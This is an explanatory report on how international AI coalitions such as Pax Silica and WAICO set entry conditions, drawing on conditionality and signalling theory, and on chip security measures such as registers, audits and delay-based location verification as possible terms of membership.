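# Entry conditions and tiers of membership in international AI coalitions

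## What AI coalitions ask of new members today

An international AI coalition is a group of governments that agree to cooperate on the chips and minerals that go into artificial intelligence, on rules and technical standards, or on the safety of AI systems. Two large ones took shape between December 2025 and July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, which deals with AI supply chains. China initiated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai body with a broader remit and an emphasis on developing countries. Each has to set entry conditions, which are the things a state must do or promise before it can join or get one of the benefits.

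Both coalitions require rather little of new members, at least on paper. The stricter requirements are mostly in American rules on who may buy advanced chips, so this section starts with those rules.

### Chips, licences and conditions

Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of AI chips, which users can own or rent. Very few firms can supply the best chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also have to be physically shipped, which makes them far easier to control than software or published ideas. Rented compute is harder to control than shipped chips, because a customer abroad can use a data centre's chips over a network without taking delivery of them.

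Washington turns this position into policy through export licences. A licence is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a particular buyer for a particular use. Officials can refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as regular reports or limits on who may use the chips. The applicant is normally the exporting company, not the government of the country receiving the chips. American rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can still fall under them.

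In *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), the think tank Atlantic Council traced the growth of US export controls from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In October 2022, Washington introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which it coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan. The AI Diffusion Framework followed in January 2025.

Conditionality means offering a reward only to states that meet stated conditions. Under graduated membership, states hold different ranks, with different duties and benefits, and may move between them. The Diffusion Framework resembled graduated membership, but countries did not join it. Washington alone sorted them into three tiers for the licensing of AI compute. The second tier included the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, which, according to the Atlantic Council, objected to the idea that they had to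 stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before there was much chance to see whether states would work their way up the tiers. All three countries have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

### Joining Pax Silica

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that the signatories seek to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres. They will also encourage partnerships on "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain, which run from energy and mineral refining through semiconductors and compute to the most advanced AI models. These commitments are worded so loosely that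 if a government did almost nothing for a year, it would be hard to show that it had broken them.

One commitment is slightly more demanding. Ten signatories repeated it in November 2026 in the San Francisco Declaration, a follow-up text that Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduced. The signatories are to help one another enforce what the text calls "our respective policies", meaning the rules by which each state keeps outsiders from getting hold of its sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, or gaining improper influence over them. Each state brings whatever rules it already has, so a state with weak export controls could sign without strengthening them.

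The United States handles admission to Pax Silica. According to Ng, Singapore's official attended the December summit at the invitation of the United States. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the initiative's architect, travelled to Abu Dhabi to sign with the Emirati minister. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that at about the same time the US ambassador to India announced that India would be invited the following month, and Helberg described talks with Saudi Arabia as in the "early stages". Public accounts of the accessions describe invitations and signatures but mention no application file or vote by existing members.

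The coalition appears to have no written criteria either, at least in public. When the news agency IANS asked Helberg about growth in June 2026, he said the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". IANS's *AI security* (2026) also reports that he praised the arrangement's flexibility. Outsiders therefore have to infer the criteria from who was admitted. The Atlantic Council did this when there were eleven members, and concluded that they seemed to have been chosen for what they could contribute. Japan and South Korea bring semiconductor manufacturing, Australia brings mineral reserves, Qatar and the UAE bring energy and capital, and Sweden brings 5G equipment. At least three members had also committed funding through their sovereign wealth funds. The inference is reasonable, though officials could identify some useful capability in almost any country after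 admitting it.

Paraguay's accession to the Pax Silica declaration in October 2026 suggests that new members may have to promise little. The official announcement, as reported in Infobae's *Estados Unidos incorporó a Paraguay a la declaración Pax Silica* (2026), mentioned a shared wish to use Paraguay's critical minerals and hydroelectric power. It named no projects, funding amounts, deadlines or stages after signing.

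The coalition grew quickly on these terms. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, and the largest increase came at a summit in Washington on 25 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten that week. Helberg put the total at 24. Thirty-five countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which let about 11 more governments associate themselves more loosely. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories of the Declaration by August, and Paraguay became the 26th on 23 October.

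These totals are not exact counts of countries. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records a signature on behalf of the whole European Union, and the membership list The National printed in June included the EU alongside Germany, Greece, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands.

The Netherlands took part in the December 2025 talks but stayed on as a non-signing partner, despite what the Atlantic Council called continued overtures from the United States. By June it had joined. It could take its time because it is home to ASML. The United States wanted the Dutch signature at least as much as the Dutch government wanted to give it, and entry conditions have little force over a state in that position.

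### What a signature brings, and what it does not

Officials have described the benefits of membership mostly as access and standing. The UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, told The National that his country would be able to fast-track investments through the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and that membership confirmed it as a trusted partner. According to the Atlantic Council, signatories are also to get "concierge" help in acquiring American AI products. Helberg has also announced Pax Pass, a scheme for pre-approved, faster processing of AI goods that partners ship through Panama.

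Under US law, signing a declaration and getting a chip licence are separate acts. The State Department runs Pax Silica, and governments sign its Declaration. The Commerce Department decides on licences, usually for a company, under export-control law and regulations, including the US chip rule of November 2026. Signing may well make officials more sympathetic, and a future rule could favour signatories, but a signature does not by itself authorise any shipments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, observed in March that Pax Silica's offer of access to the full range of AI technology came with no licensing requirements "yet".

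In June 2026, the month of the Washington summit, the Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to disable access to its two latest AI models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", The National reported. That included the citizens of every other Pax Silica state. The order concerned models, not chips, so it is only a parallel, but it shows that a partner government's signature does not guarantee access. A State Department representative told the paper that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible aims.

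So the terms that bite are those a government could attach to a licence, or write into a coalition's membership rules if it chose to. There are four main ones:

- A chip security standard is a requirement on chips or data centres that makes theft, relocation or tampering harder, or easier to detect.
- A non-diversion assurance is a promise by a government or firm that the chips it receives will not be diverted, that is, that neither the chips nor their computing power will pass to a user who is not allowed to have them.
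- Customer screening means that a data centre checks who its customers are, who owns them and what they do with the computing power.
- A safety testing commitment is a promise that developers or a public body will test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

The Pax Silica Declaration's closest equivalent to any of these appears to be the promise to cooperate on protecting sensitive technologies. That promise is far less specific than a stated test that a data centre in a member state could pass or fail.

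### Joining WAICO

WAICO began more formally. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Besides China, the founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, which has also joined Pax Silica. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI "for the benefit of all humanity". However, it is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

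The most concrete account of what WAICO members will do together comes from the RCC, a body for cooperation on communications among post-Soviet states, six of which are founding members of WAICO. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 AI training places over five years for developing countries, but he did so in China's name, and there is no sign that a state must join WAICO to benefit.

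The rules on joining and leaving are much less clear. The ministry's summary of the agreement covers the organisation's legal status, purpose and seat, but not how a later applicant gets in, who could refuse it, or how a member withdraws. The available statements are general welcomes. At the proposal stage, Chinese Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu described membership as open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. In June 2026, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* relayed China's welcome to "all parties".

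Practice so far fits those words. Eight more states signed within about two weeks of the ceremony, bringing the total to 37: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. Fudan University's notice, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), describes ambassadors and ministers signing in the presence of a Chinese official or on their own, and mentions no review beforehand. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November and that a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of 38 founding members. This is a personal post relaying the ministry's briefing, so it is weaker evidence than the official record would be. The additional member could be a later signatory, or China itself if the original count of 29 left it out.

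The spokesman also described China as "taking the lead" in ratifying, which suggests that most signatories have yet to do so. Domestic ratification may be the only real obstacle for a government that wants to join.

### A narrow club or an open door

The two coalitions are usually taken to represent opposite ideas of membership, one a smaller group with shared commitments and the other the widest possible group with light duties. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast most carefully in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing in the month before the signing. They recorded how fifteen AI governance bodies and texts admit members and what each emphasises. Four screen entrants by shared values. For instance, the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020,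 defines itself by human rights and its members' democratic values. WAICO's proposed design requires only that a member be a sovereign state.

Guey and colleagues then gave each body a score for its outlook. They rated how strongly its founding text stresses various principles, each at 0, 0.5 or 1, and computed

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU's AI Act scored −2.0 and WAICO +2.0. Besides WAICO, only China's own 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a clear tilt towards sovereignty and development and no anchoring in human rights, and that initiative is a declaration with no organisation behind it. They read the pattern as a trade-off in which the clubs accept a smaller membership to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts thin shared norms to gain a broader one.

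This is useful, but the scores should not carry much weight. Guey and colleagues had to rate WAICO on a founding statement, while they rated several of its rivals on negotiated legal texts, and they acknowledge that early declarations tend to be less specific than mature law. They also gave WAICO one point out of five for institutional arrangements (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership). The July signing improved on that, but there is still no public answer on who pays and who decides.

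Pax Silica is not among the fifteen, and it would fit badly with the Western clubs that are. It admits Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, so liberal democracy is not a condition of entry. A country needs capability and an American invitation to join. The coalition has grown from seven signatories to 26 in under a year. The Atlantic Council had warned that the early members depended on outside countries for minerals, and that excluding those countries would give competitors an opening. Argentina, Kazakhstan and Paraguay, which all have minerals to offer, have signed since there were eleven signatories.

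The supposedly demanding club rests on a non-binding declaration, while WAICO, the open organisation, rests on an agreement that states sign and then ratify. That agreement may still impose only light duties, and until those duties are clear, nobody can say which of the two binds its members more.

On entry conditions, the coalitions differ mainly in what each founder can refuse. An organisation that welcomes every government cannot use admission as a reward, though it could still reserve training places or technical help for members that meet some test. The United States can keep a state out of Pax Silica and, separately, withhold chips from that state's companies. Withholding chips would hurt much more than exclusion, and the Declaration so far does not mention it.

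## When a state accepts entry conditions

Some governments want advanced chips badly enough that they would probably accept much stricter terms than those in the Pax Silica Declaration. How strict the terms should be depends partly on what a coalition's founder wants them to achieve. An entry condition can change a state's behaviour, as when a government passes an export-control law because it must have one to join. It can also reveal what kind of state the applicant already is, since a government that means to cheat may find the condition too burdensome to meet. One condition can serve both purposes, but changing it to serve one better sometimes makes it serve the other worse.

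### Conditions that change behaviour

The best-known account of how conditions change behaviour comes from the European Union's eastern enlargement, which brought in twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist. In *Governance by conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) used an external incentives model to explain why candidates adopted EU rules. The EU offers a government a reward for adopting specific rules, and the government accepts if it thinks the reward outweighs the drawbacks of complying. If it refuses or fails to comply, the EU typically withholds the reward but adds no punishment.

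Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restated the model and listed what makes such an offer more likely to work. Larger rewards work better, so money and power are more effective than praise, and full membership is more effective than a looser association. Rewards that come sooner also work better, because governments are reluctant to make large sacrifices now for a benefit that may arrive under their successors.

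The conditions also need to be clear. A government that cannot tell what it has to do tends to delay, do too little or take the wrong measures. Regular feedback helps, as does stating plainly which conditions are non-negotiable. The Pax Silica Declaration is loosely worded and provides little of this clarity.

A candidate has to comply before it gets its reward, so it needs to believe both the founder's promise to reward compliance and its threat to withhold the reward otherwise. What makes the threat more credible can make the promise less so. A founder that has little need of the candidate can easily turn it away, but it also loses little by breaking its promise. The United States had more need of the Netherlands in Pax Silica because ASML is based there, so an American promise was easy to believe and a threat to leave the country out was hard to believe. As a founder puts time and money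 into preparing a candidate during a long accession, its promise also becomes easier to believe and its threat harder.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expect a candidate to take an offer more seriously if the existing members agree on it and apply the same conditions over time and to every applicant. The United States has a poor record by this standard. It soon dropped the Diffusion Framework and later cut off its partners' citizens from Anthropic's models.

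Finally, a condition may be hard to accept for domestic reasons. It may lose a government votes or coalition partners, or hurt groups strong enough to block it. Some governments are willing to comply but lack the money or trained officials. A condition can also be easier to accept than it looks from abroad, because a government that already wants a reform can use an outside condition to overcome resistance at home.

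Decent evidence supports the model in its original setting. The case studies behind *Governance by conditionality* suggested that whether EU conditions worked depended mainly on credibility and domestic cost, and Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) found strong effects on democracy across 36 countries where the EU offered the prospect of membership. The 2017 paper again singled out credibility, but it only reviewed existing studies, several by Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier themselves.

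The bigger problem is that evidence from the EU may not apply to AI coalitions. EU membership brings money, a vast market and a vote on future laws, and nobody has offered anything comparable to a signatory of Pax Silica. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also tested two rival explanations: that the EU persuades governments its rules are right, and that governments copy rules they think will solve their own problems. Persuasion and imitation mattered mostly where the EU had not made membership conditional on the rules. If an AI coalition has only a small reward to offer, they may matter more than the external incentives model implies.

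### The decision to join, in numbers

A short inequality captures most of this reasoning and adapts it to a world with two rival coalitions. A state joins if

qB − K − L > O

B is the benefit of membership, and q is the state's estimate of the chance that the founder will deliver it. K is the cost of complying with the entry conditions. L is the value of any ties with a rival power that the state loses by joining, and O is what the rival offers a state that stays out.

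Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat rivals as a matter of credibility. The EU's conditions become less credible if another power offers a comparable reward on easier terms, which they call "cross-conditionality". Keeping L and O separate makes it easier to see how an exclusivity clause, which bars members from also joining a rival coalition, affects the decision. Clarity has no separate term. A vague condition lowers q, because the state cannot be sure the founder will agree that it has complied, and can raise K through wasted effort.

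The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Case | qB | K | L | Value of joining | O | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusivity clause, q = 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Joins |
| Exclusivity clause, q = 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Stays out |
| Exclusivity clause, q = 0.95 | 9.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | Joins |

Without the exclusivity clause, the state joins if it puts the chance of delivery above 60%, but the clause raises that threshold to 90%. A founder that wants exclusivity therefore has to be much more trustworthy than one that doesn't, or offer more.

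The clause may also reduce trust in the founder. A state that has cut its ties with the rival has fewer alternatives, so it is in a weaker position if the founder delivers late or adds new demands. A sensible government will foresee this and lower its estimate of q before signing. The jump to 0.95 in the last row is then harder to achieve than it looks, because the clause itself lowers q.

The inequality also uses averages, which may understate how cautious governments are. In the last row, the state still has a 5% chance of losing 3 by complying, giving up ties worth 4 and receiving nothing. The rival may not renew its offer afterwards. A government that would lose office over such an outcome could reasonably refuse even though 2.5 is more than 2.

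Nothing so far covers the credibility of the threat. Suppose the state could sign, ignore the conditions, and still have some chance p of getting the benefit. It loses L either way, so L drops out of the comparison, and complying is worthwhile only if

(q − p)B > K

With q = 0.8, B = 10 and K = 3, p has to be below 0.5 for the state to comply. If the state thinks it has at least an even chance of getting the chips without complying, it will sign but not comply. States with something the founder badly needs, such as a critical mineral or a lot of capital, are most likely to think so.

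Pax Silica's rapid growth fits this calculation. Members have to do almost nothing to comply with its Declaration, so K is close to zero. L can also be close to zero, since Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Even a small, uncertain benefit then makes joining worthwhile. The growth is therefore weak evidence of how many governments would accept a chip security standard or a non-diversion assurance, either of which would raise K.

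### Conditions that reveal reliability

A founder often cannot tell which applicants will keep their promises, because all of them have a reason to sound sincere. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, studied this problem in NATO's enlargement to Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. He examined a conjecture by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal that organisations will set stricter membership conditions when they are less certain what other states want. Accepting the conditions then signals commitment, because states that are committed to cooperation will be willing to meet them and less committed states will not.

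An entry condition shows which states are reliable only if the burden of meeting it outweighs the benefits of entry for unreliable states but not for reliable ones. A high joining fee that every state could pay equally easily would raise money, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two.

In another invented example, entry is worth 8 to each of two states. One is reliable, and compliance costs it 3 for inspectors and paperwork. The other has the same expenses but also makes a profit of 6 by reselling chips to prohibited buyers. If the condition stops all of this trade, compliance costs the second state 9. The reliable state gains 5 by joining and the second would lose 1, so only the reliable state joins, and the founder can tell from their choices which is which.

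Now suppose that monitoring is weak and stops only a third of the resale. The second state gives up 2 of its 6 in profit, so compliance costs it 5 in total. It still gains 3 by joining, so it joins. The same condition no longer separates the two states, and the founder has admitted a member that will go on reselling. For the condition to work again, monitoring would have to stop more than five-sixths of the resale (3 + 6 × 5/6 = 8). If it stopped only half, the second state would still join, so acceptance would not show the founder which state is reliable.

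The two jobs conflict over how big the reward should be. On the external incentives model, a bigger reward makes a condition more effective, but it can also keep the condition from revealing that a state is unreliable. If the benefit in the example rises from 8 to 10, the reseller joins even under perfect monitoring, because 10 is more than 9. That might still be a good result, since the reseller stops reselling, but the founder doesn't learn that the reseller is unreliable, and the reselling will resume if monitoring later slackens. When monitoring is weak to begin with, the bigger reward only makes entry more attractive to a state that will cheat.

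Chips make this problem worse than in most clubs because members can misuse the reward itself. A larger allocation gives a state that plans to resell chips more to sell, so it may value entry more than an honest state does.

A founder that cannot monitor well could try to make entry burdensome for everyone. In the weak-monitoring case, an extra 4 in general expenses would raise the reliable state's cost to 7 and the reseller's to 9. The reseller would stay out again, but the reliable state's benefit of 8 would now exceed its cost by only 1. Another honest state with fewer trained officials, whose cost started at 5, would now face a cost of 9 and stay out too. The founder could easily mistake this state for a reseller. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier rightly treat capacity as separate from willingness. Technical help with compliance is one way to distinguish the two, because it lowers the honest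 state's costs without replacing the reseller's lost profits.

Pressure also makes it harder for a state to show that it can be trusted. *IMF Conditionality and the Local Ownership of Reforms* (2020) raises this problem in connection with the Greek bailouts, where lenders paid out money in return for reforms. On such hard terms, a government has little room to "credibly signal" that it has become a trustworthy partner, because it needs the cash and will carry out the reforms whether it believes in them or plans to reverse them later. An AI coalition could leave room for such a signal by making some commitments voluntary. A state that opens its data centres to inspection when it doesn't have to reveals more about itself than one that does so to get the next shipment.

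Reliable states may want strict conditions because unreliable states would find them harder to meet. The UAE, for instance, has presented its Pax Silica membership as confirmation that it is a trusted partner, but an untrustworthy state could sign the Declaration just as easily. A demanding, well-monitored condition would serve the UAE better than an easy one.

NATO's enlargement also affected countries outside the alliance. Kydd called it a dilemma because admitting new members can build trust with them while breaking trust with a state left outside. A founder therefore has to weigh what it learns about its members against the hostility it may create elsewhere.

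### Admitting states in sequence

A founder also has to decide the order in which to admit members. It could invite everyone to write the rules together, or start with the keenest states and add others later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that there are advantages to starting small and admitting states in sequence according to their preferences. They argued that earlier research had concentrated on why states want international organisations and neglected admission standards and the order and speed of entry.

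As a simple example, suppose four states are considering a rule on chip security that can range from very loose (0) to very strict (10).

| State | Strictness it would choose | Strictest rule it would accept in order to be a member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 5 |

Suppose that four states, A to D, can each block a rule stricter than the one they would choose when they take part in founding a coalition. If all four found it together, they agree on a strictness of 2, because D blocks anything higher. If A and B found it alone, they agree on 8 and then offer C membership at that level. C would have preferred 4, but it joins because it would rather be in at 8 than out. It cannot loosen the rule afterwards because A and B refuse. The coalition then has three members at a strictness of 8, instead of four at 2.

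D stays out for now, but membership may become more valuable as the coalition grows, and D may then accept a rule it once thought too strict. If so, the founders eventually get all four states at 8, which they could not have achieved by starting with all four.

Downs and colleagues describe the result of sequential admission as an unusual kind of "structure-induced equilibrium", an outcome that procedures keep stable even though some members would prefer a different one. Its stability therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. If a simple majority could change the chip rule, A and B would still outvote C, but once D joined, the vote would be tied at two against two. With one more member like D, the newer members could outvote the founders and change the rule.

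Organisations often start small and grow, but this is weak evidence that their founders planned it that way. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* presents deliberate planning as one of many possible explanations. Late entrants may not have been interested earlier, or may have been unable to meet the conditions.

The obvious objection is that late entrants had no say in the rules. C has to live with a rule twice as strict as the one it would have chosen because others joined first. Candidates for EU membership were in a similar position. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier write that the EU and its existing members influenced each other, whereas for the candidates the process became a "one-way street for downloading EU policies". Governments may put less effort into rules they regard as somebody else's, and developing countries that hear about an AI coalition only once its terms are final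 have good reason to resent it.

Defenders of sequential admission can reply that C is free to refuse, joins because it is better off inside, and gets a vote on later rules. They can also argue that if C and D had taken part from the start, the strict rule would not have been adopted, and there might be no effective protection against chip theft.

This reply is reasonable as long as the coalition leaves outsiders no worse off than before. It is much weaker when the members control something outsiders need. Suppose C could buy chips freely before the coalition existed but can now buy them only as a member. C still prefers joining to staying out, but mainly because the founders have made staying out worse. Its acceptance then shows that it had no good alternative, not that it finds the rules fair. AI coalitions could easily create this situation, because few firms supply the best chips. Founders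 could soften the problem by consulting likely entrants early or by promising to review the rules once membership has grown, though a genuine review could make the rules less strict.

The main advantage of admitting states in sequence is that a small first group can agree on demanding rules more easily than a larger one. Pax Silica admitted states this way, but its seven original signatories did not agree on such rules before they let others in. The members now have very different interests, which makes a strict common standard harder to negotiate. The United States can still impose one through its chip licences, or start again with a smaller group inside the coalition.

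## Chip security standards as an entry term

In the earlier example of the state that resold chips, the founder could use entry conditions to identify honest applicants only if monitoring stopped most of the resale. A chip security standard is one way to get that monitoring. Such standards range in strictness from requiring guards and good locks at the data centre to requiring chips that stop working unless an outside party keeps approving them.

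### What a coalition can require

The lightest requirement is a secure data centre, with controlled entry, vetted staff and networks that are hard to break into. Large operators already do much of this, and the requirement gives a founder no power over the chips. But a founder can set the standard very high. The American research institute RAND grades the protection of AI models from SL1 to SL5. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached SL3, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A coalition that required SL4 at the time would have excluded its own members' companies.

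The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 tied this kind of security to chip access. Data-centre operators could apply for "validated end user" status, which let them bring advanced chips into approved sites abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet standards for cyber security, physical security and staff vetting, and report to the Commerce Department. The cyber security benchmark was FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline that US agencies apply to unclassified cloud services. The US chip rule of November 2026 abolished the programme, but a coalition could still borrow its conditions.

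A register of chips would be more demanding. Each chip would get a unique ID, and everyone who makes, sells or resells it would report the transfer. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every firm in the chain would have a reason to check its buyers.

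A dishonest holder could sell a chip and still report having it, so inspectors need to check the chips physically. Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips. Random audits are likely to catch a large diversion. If inspectors check 60 of a data centre's chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing when 5% are gone, but only about a 26% chance when 0.5% are gone.

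Location verification checks the register remotely. Tamper evidence shows whether someone has interfered with the equipment, and its simplest form is a broken seal on a server cabinet. With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and a verifier compares the record with the approved version.

The most demanding measures limit what the chip can do. Belfield describes networking limits, which cap how fast chips exchange data so that a buyer cannot join thousands of them into a training cluster. With remote enforcement, a chip slows down or stops unless an outside party keeps renewing its certificate. Under multiparty control, several parties must approve a large training run before the chips will start it.

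### How location verification works

The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) and Belfield both describe versions of it, which go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in the chip. Only that chip can sign messages with the key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
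2. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Because the number is new, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. Servers elsewhere do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside the area where all their circles overlap.

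The maximum distance is

d = v(t − p) / 2

Here t is the measured delay, p is the shortest time in which the chip can sign, and v is the speed of the signal. The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each extra millisecond of delay adds about 100 km to the maximum distance.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A server in Singapore contacts a chip and receives a signed reply after 6 milliseconds. Signing takes at least 1 millisecond, which leaves at most 5 for the round trip. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 27 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Even if the verifier assumes the speed of light in a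 vacuum and allows no time for signing, the limit is 900 km, which still rules out mainland China.

Now suppose the reply takes 30 milliseconds. The limit is 2,900 km, so the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a slow connection. A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. (Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take "a few microseconds" longer to reply. Over that distance the difference would be tens of milliseconds, which makes it much easier to detect.)

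Precision depends on how close the servers are to the chip and how directly the cables run. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* doubted that the delay could place a chip more precisely than its country. Near a border, even the country could be difficult to determine. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, plus the signing time, to rule out China.

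A smuggler could also defeat the method by extracting a chip's key and having an ordinary computer answer from the licensed site. Without the key, a relay at that site would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait, which only adds delay. An attacker might also compromise one of the servers. The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip, since it can train models on a private network without ever answering. A standard therefore needs a deadline after which a missing response counts as a failed check and triggers an inspection. A chip that passes every check may still be used by a prohibited customer, which only customer screening can detect.

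### What exists in late 2026

Nvidia already has much of the necessary technology. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) reports that every Nvidia data-centre GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work, leaves the factory with a digital certificate. Software called Fleet Intelligence collects data such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs it with the certificate and sends it to Nvidia. According to NVIDIA (2026), the software became generally available in May, and the part installed by customers is open source so that they can audit it.

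Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, enrolment became a condition of official Nvidia partnership for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

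Nvidia's rule for foreign neoclouds is probably the closest thing in operation to a chip security standard as an entry term, though a supplier imposes it on companies and governments have no part in admission. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that it covers just over 100,000 GPUs, when Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service alone, and that the company had disclosed no penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) added that Nvidia had not given a start date or explained how it would verify location during audits. A rule for neoclouds might also miss smugglers who buy chips through shell companies and research projects, as some have done according to an investigation cited by Tom's Hardware.

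| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data-centre security | In use |
| Firmware attestation | In use on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Location estimates from network delay | Between pilot and routine use |
| International chip register | Design |
| Remote enforcement and multiparty control | Designs |

Congress may soon make some of this compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the Act is not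 yet law.

The March text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The wording quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would let Commerce choose location signals or settle for "periodic" audits of the site, which is looser than the mandatory location tracking that press summaries often describe. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because operators who know the date can move incriminating equipment first. She also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. A more useful provision would require firms to tell Commerce when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering, which would deal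 with disconnected chips, at least on paper.

The Act would apply to exports to any foreign country, so accepting its requirements would not set Pax Silica members apart. It could still make a coalition standard easier to adopt, because buyers would need a chip security mechanism anyway. The coalition could then reward states whose chips keep passing the checks, for instance with faster licences.

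### Two proposals that tie chips to membership

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make access to chips a reward for joining an international system of AI oversight. It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An International AI Agency would set equivalent safeguards for frontier AI. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states the agency had found compliant.

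Belfield proposes four phases. Exporting states would first set up chip identities and a register, then add random audits and a clear record of who is responsible for each chip. Hardware features such as location verification would follow once engineers had developed them. Only in the last phase would members withhold chips from states outside the agency. The founders would therefore have monitoring in place before making access to chips depend on it.

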